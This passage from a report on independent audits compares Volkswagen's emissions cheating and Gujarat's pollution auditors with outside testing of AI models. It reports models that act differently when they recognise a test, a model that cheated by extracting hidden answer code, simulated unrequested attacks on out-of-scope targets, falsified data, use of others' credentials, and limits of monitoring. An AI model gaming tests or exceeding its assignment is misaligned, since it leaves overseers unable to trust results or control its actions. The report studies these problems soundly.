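The study led California's regulator and the EPA to investigate. When they demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed defeat devices. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a later total of about 590,000, including larger diesels. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

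The earliest of these cars were 2009 models, so the official test had missed the software for years. Repeating it would only have produced more passing results. The engineers who found the problem used a different test, on a small budget and with no payment from the carmaker.

### How regulators changed the tests

A week after the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), a news digest from the trade association NACS, reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. Carmakers find it much harder to write software for a test whose pattern they do not know. The EPA and California also approved most of Volkswagen's proposed repairs but rejected one for Passats with manual gearboxes.

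European regulators had begun to change their tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, using data mostly from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing a road test. The European Union made that test compulsory for new types of car from September 2017, but at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

In Europe, a carmaker applies to a national authority for approval, and testing companies known as technical services do much of the work. A maker could choose among countries and pay the testers directly, much as FIGG chose and paid its own reviewer in Miami. An EU law that has applied since September 2020 requires regular audits of the technical services and requires national authorities to review one another and test a sample of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests, order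 recalls and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. The Commission proposed in 2016 to end direct payments from makers to testers, but the final law relies mainly on closer supervision.

Road emissions do seem to have fallen. Roadside sensors in Paris and other European cities later recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. These measurements cannot show how much of the difference came from the new test and how much from better exhaust treatment or fear of another scandal, though makers had little reason to fit better equipment while passing the old test was enough.

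### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines it to include a change in behaviour as well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats recognising a test as an ability and acting on it as a separate tendency that is harder to measure. Volkswagen's software did both, but a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

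Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They showed the models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models the newest scored highest.

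They regard this as an upper bound, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. But the method assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The real-use records also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a phase of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3. Over that phase, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that the phase had included no training on alignment tests. Throughout the phase, the model made no such remarks in tests of ability.

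A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. In one of the tests, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of runs to 2.7 per cent after further training. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

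According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's documentation reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

### What happens to a clean result

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. If the test resembles real use, the calculation used earlier for aircraft software lets an assessor be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. If the model recognised the test in 800 runs and might have behaved differently if it had not, only the other 200 count as evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about 15 in 1,000. If it also recognised some tests without mentioning it, the limit is higher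 still, by an amount the assessor does not know.

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose frequent cheating also prevented METR from reliably measuring its abilities. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. The model's obvious faults partly reassured METR, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse ones. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether such a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

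In the most direct comparison of tests with real use, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models remarked that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

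The model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, and it comes from the company that makes the models.

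A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post whose author calls it very tentative, reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in one task 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a behavioural benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Together, these results mean that an assessor cannot simply correct a score for awareness, because the error can go in either direction.

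### How far the comparison with Volkswagen holds

In both cases, behaviour in the test differs from behaviour in use, and repeating the test will not expose the difference. Hsu and Arnesen found the difference much as the West Virginia engineers did, by comparing the test with ordinary conditions. But Hsu and Arnesen work for OpenAI and could use its records, whereas the engineers needed only cars that Volkswagen had already sold.

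Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, using a short list of signals that other engineers could find and remove. An AI model's ability to spot tests instead arises in training, without anyone writing a rule for it. It depends on cues that nobody has fully listed and tends to grow as models improve. Fines can deter a company from cheating, but they cannot directly prevent a side effect that its staff may not have noticed. A developer that knew of the effect and advertised a clean score without mentioning it would be closer to Volkswagen's position.

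Researchers also disagree about how sinister the behaviour is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI's Dan Selsam warning that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for any long-term goal beyond the task. Both could be right, since a model without such a goal can still produce misleading test results.

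### Proposed remedies

Tests are hard to make realistic because models notice invented data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep rebuilding their tests. Models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations. Li and colleagues propose that developers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so that readers of a safety case can discount the results accordingly. Imperfect tests still have some value, since in OpenAI's study the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

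**Monitoring in real use** is the equivalent of testing cars already on the road. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and use, and has AI agents search for failures with large amounts of computing power. According to Infobae, these searches found models that had used other people's credentials and invented records without telling the user. However, monitoring finds some problems only after they have happened, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm. It may also miss rare failures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

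Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers detected signs of test recognition in the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama 3.3, without asking it anything. In other experiments, strengthening or suppressing such signals changed how safely models behaved. An assessor could suppress them to check whether a good result holds when the model no longer treats the situation as a test. The methods are new, and a signal found in one model may not mean the same thing in another. Apollo Research argues that assessors need access to a model's internal activity because tests based only on its answers are becoming less reliable. For closed models, only the developer can grant that access.

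## Factories in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

The bridge designer in Miami and many European carmakers chose and paid the firms that checked their work. Those cases cannot show how much the arrangement mattered, because nobody saw the same checkers work under different terms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that made this comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where auditors measure pollution from factories. The economists ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

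### Audits sold below cost

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to hire outside auditors, because state inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. An audit team visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

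The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any firm that filed false reports. Proposals for AI auditing include similar safeguards, such as accreditation.

In Gujarat, a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

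### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
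- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on a common scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and for air separately, then averaged those two figures. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

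Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

### What the repeat readings showed

The legal limit for dust and soot in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The repeat readings did not cluster in that range, as they would have if factories had been aiming just below the limit.

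| Result late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all readings that auditors wrongly passed | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The understatement was large in practical terms. One common test of waste water measures how much oxygen the waste uses up, because losing oxygen can suffocate life in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the standard deviation was 203 at factories that discharged without further treatment. An understatement of 0.30 standard deviations on this test would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the limit.

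About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre to which the four economists belong, gives the fall as 28 per cent for air and water pollutants together. Nearly all of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules widened the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

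The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. They probably cut the most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator's records show that when its own inspectors found a factory at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or disconnected the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Accurate reports improved conduct where a factory expected punishment, and an accurate audit would probably need a comparable consequence behind it to improve an AI developer's conduct.

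Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits, but the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show that paying auditors from a central pool would have worked alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them could work alone. If a pool pays the auditors but factories still choose them, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it to the factory. If auditors are assigned at random without a fixed fee, the price stays too low to pay for the measurements.

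The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new rules, the bonus for accuracy and the repeat measurements. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The jump is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but attributing it to the bonus assumes that nothing else changed for those factories at the start of 2010. At factories under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately once the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients, which suggests that fear of a repeat visit matters.

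The improvement did not come only from attracting more honest audit firms. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new ones.

Gujarat reformed its audit system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, but factories still pay a fixed charge for the audit, according to J-PAL. The state evidently thought it more important to stop factories choosing the auditor and bargaining over the fee than to stop their money reaching the auditor. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment and forbid auditors to check their own work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets auditors accept work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company.

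### Readings and judgements

The repeat visits worked because a chimney reading has a right answer, within the limits of the instruments and daily variation. A second team could repeat the reading a few days later with the same equipment in the same place, and compare the result with the legal limit. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. If the developer keeps a copy of the model version that the auditor tested, a second team can rerun the test and compare how often the model complies with dangerous requests. The second team can also check whether the company's logs support its statements about security.

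Other conclusions depend on judgement. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, or whether the remaining risk justifies a release, and no later measurement would show which of them was right. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second opinion could then reward the most conventional view. Judgements about rare disasters are even harder to score, because most reckless decisions do not lead to disaster.

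Random assignment was easy to arrange in Gujarat because it had hundreds of factories and several dozen audit firms. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and an auditor needs time to learn how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning a client's affairs takes a lot of work, as with company accounts.

### Enron and the auditing of accounts

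Company accounts fall between the two kinds of check. An auditor can confirm a bank balance by asking the bank, but must judge what a long-term contract is worth or whether a debt belongs on the company's books. Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts in partnerships outside its accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it was strict.

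Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Andersen had a famous name to protect and still approved Enron's accounts, which is evidence against relying on reputation alone to keep auditors strict.

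Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a client and moved the choice of auditor from the managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

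It is hard to establish whether the limits on other services improved audits, because Congress introduced them together with the new board and applied them to all listed companies. A later fall in accounting scandals could have come from the limits, the board, or the fear that Andersen's collapse caused at other firms. Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, found that the ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

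### Who could pay for AI audits

AI assessors now get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may start "rubber stamping", even unintentionally. They list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

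A pool in which a regulator held the money and assigned the auditors would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or beat the fee down, as FIGG did in Miami. The scheme would need a law and a regulator able to judge auditors' competence, and the regulator could come under pressure, as FAA managers did from Boeing. Staff would also be scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise in one danger. A random draw could assign biologists to investigate deception, so the regulator would have to draw from a short list of suitable auditors.

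The industry could start a fund sooner without a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. That would give assessors steadier income than philanthropy does. But the contributors would be the companies under assessment, and they could stop paying after an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy would prevent them from withdrawing, but it would require legislation and add some cost for developers. Under either kind of fund, assessors would still have an incentive to please developers if each developer chose its own assessor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats collecting the money and selecting the verifiers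 as separate problems.

Insurers would have the same reason to want accurate audits as the Hartford boiler company had. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance, and points to the American car insurers that fund an institute that rates car safety. An insurer can also have a wider interest in safety than its customer. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the fireproofing than the owner does.

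This incentive extends only as far as the insurer's liability. The British boiler insurers sometimes skipped inspections when a policy covered only £100, and an AI insurer would have little financial reason to study a catastrophe that cost far more than its policy limit. Insurers could price ordinary failures from past claims, but there are no past claims for the worst harms that proponents of AI audits fear. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. Two of the paper's authors have an interest in this question because they work for an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. The company has also given money to Brundage's own auditing institute, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

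Business customers could pay instead. They would want to know whether the model works for them, and would have less reason to pay for tests of whether it helps strangers make weapons. Each customer could also wait for another to buy the audit and then read the result.

Changing who pays AI auditors would also leave open who checks their work. In Gujarat, colleges checked the auditors through repeat visits. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board. Repeating even a sample of AI audits would take up more of the same scarce specialists' time and require developers to open confidential systems to a second team.

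## GPT-6 Astra: outside testing of an AI model before release

Outsiders already test some AI models before release, usually on terms that the developer sets. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The oldest evaluation that METR lists, a report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dates from the same month. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was founded by nine countries and the European Union in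 November 2024 and now concentrates on shared methods for measuring advanced AI.

### How a pre-release test works

The developer first gives the testers access to a version of the model. The version that customers get is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software blocks some of the harmful answers it still produces. To measure how much the model could help a determined attacker, testers need a version without these protections, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" or "railfree". SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both a launch candidate and a railfree version for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Some testers also receive the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which can show whether it is holding back on purpose.

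The testers then give the model tasks, of which question sets with known answers are the quickest to run. One set from SecureBio has 322 questions about doing and troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses, and 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on it. In longer tasks, the model does a practical job, such as finding a security flaw in a real program. Testers can also put the model in a simulated workplace and see whether it takes a shortcut it shouldn't.

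A model may score low only because the testers did not get its best performance. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation, using better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts and more computing power. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the best models seem to improve. For this reason, OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra results as a lower bound.

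Deciding how to score refusals also requires judgement. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. It set a warning level of 80 per cent, which is what the experts' most common answers scored. Astra answered 63.33 per cent correctly, but it declined to answer many questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90 per cent, above the warning level. OpenAI used the higher figure as a precaution. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests, so OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards for biology and chemistry.

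Finally, the testers report to the developer, which usually publishes a summary in the model's system card. Under contract terms OpenAI has published, results from an unreleased model are the company's confidential information, and testers need its written approval to publish them. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline, including METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

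### What outside testers found in Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. It assessed the model under its own Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

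Several outside groups tested Astra before its release. SecureBio examined its knowledge of biology. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability and described the tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems, tried to hijack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in the material the model was working on. Apollo Research looked for deception, and AISI looked for actions outside the model's assignment.

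| Tester | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Correct answers about human pathogens, leaving out refusals | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Irregular | Hacking challenges solved on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Gray Swan | Estimated success rate of hidden instructions over 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Apollo Research | Runs in which the model falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
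| AISI | Simulated runs with an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The table mixes measures of Astra's capabilities with measures of its behavior. Its hacking ability rose sharply, but Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The evidence that best fits the definition of Critical came from inside OpenAI. The company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The outside hacking tests alone might have supported a lower rating, but OpenAI's staff had stronger evidence and used it to support the higher one.

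On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rates in the table come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks harmed no real system. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards for the test, so the rates do not describe the released product. AISI also noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, which makes it harder to predict what the model would do outside the tests.

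OpenAI's own tests found the opposite. In one, a model struggling with very hard tasks had an off-limits target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because the situations differed and a model may behave well in one and badly in another. The outside tests added information, because a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparisons would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was better at staying within its limits.

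The wording of the task also had a large effect. In AISI's results in the September system card, Astra acted outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its measured rate of this kind of misbehaviour is 0.4, 12 or 29 per cent, depending on the test conditions, so any one of these figures means little without its conditions.

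None of the outside testers could stop the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited number of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users and software developers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a monitoring system can pause a conversation when it detects signs of serious misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

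### Four days instead of twenty

Readers of a test result rarely learn how much time the testers had. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest that evaluators answer publicly. SecureBio follows its own rules, which expand on AEF-1.

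SecureBio's answers for Astra are the most informative so far. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days of evaluation and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. SecureBio then received only four of those days. Its disclosure says an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days. Apollo Research had three days, with high-volume access for two of them.

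These terms were not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator who refuses the terms gets no access. The bridge reviewer in Miami also accepted a short schedule, but SecureBio told readers about its own.

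Short schedules first rule out slower work, such as the manual testing that takes AISI's specialists a week or more. Four days is enough for question sets and some automated tasks, but leaves little time to follow up on a surprising answer.

They also make rare behaviour harder to detect. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in n runs is:

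1 − (1 − p)^n

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs. At that rate, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have a 16 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would probably report that Astra never falsified data. The chance would be 82 per cent with 1,000 runs, and seeing it would be almost certain with the 10,000 that Apollo used. Apollo still did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because its testing period was short and Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

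Limited access also restricts what testers can conclude. Apollo could not see the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's remarks about being tested with those of an older model, GPT-5.5. Testers who see only a model's answers can still count its failures, but they are less likely to find out why those failures happened.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, it met a problem that more time would not have solved. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model's success rate drops to 50 per cent. This length is the model's time horizon.

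Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs and published three estimates.

The choice matters a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 70 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% range |
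|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tasks |

The horizon is shorter than 70 hours in the first row, because the model fails most of the tasks, and longer than that in the last row. Each method has a fault. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the range reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

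METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company whose model METR was testing. Cheating also affects other evaluators' tests, and in July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations.

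METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. It understood the review to be only a check for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

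### Do the results change decisions?

The clearest case of tests stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests went badly. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result, even when that means giving up a product launch. But the decision followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and politicians were paying close attention, so it is weaker evidence of what a company would do in a quieter year. It also doesn't show that outside tests have the same influence.

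The documented effects of outside tests are smaller. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. Over several weeks they recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers improved the evidence behind the release, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they changed the decision.

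OpenAI says it repaired weaknesses that attackers found in Astra's safeguards and retested the model against attacks from earlier rounds. It describes its own staff's work and outsiders' work as one programme, so it is hard to know how much the outsiders contributed. AISI's early results on out-of-scope actions appeared in the system card on launch day, and AISI published its own report 25 days later. OpenAI could defend the release because Astra did better than the model already on sale in most of its tests, and it had added monitoring. But AISI, a government institute, had found a serious fault in Astra, and OpenAI alone decided how much that finding mattered. For a new drug, the FDA would have made that decision under the 1938 drug law.

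### Government testers

The main civilian tester in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government recently added "superintelligence" to its name and changed its initials to CAISSI. The Associated Press reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

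CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The Associated Press contrasts CAISSI's work with that of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national standards.

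Security agencies are responsible for a second American scheme. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability. Participating developers give the government access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". That is about as long as the 20 business days in AEF-1 and far longer than SecureBio had, but these tests cover only cybersecurity. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports a White House official's statement that the government had completed the framework by its deadline. In September, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

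There is a case for secrecy, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not take developers' money, assess the standards as a third party, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would add a second opinion and preserve secrecy, but the public still could not see what a model had passed, so it could do little for public trust unless people already trusted the agencies.

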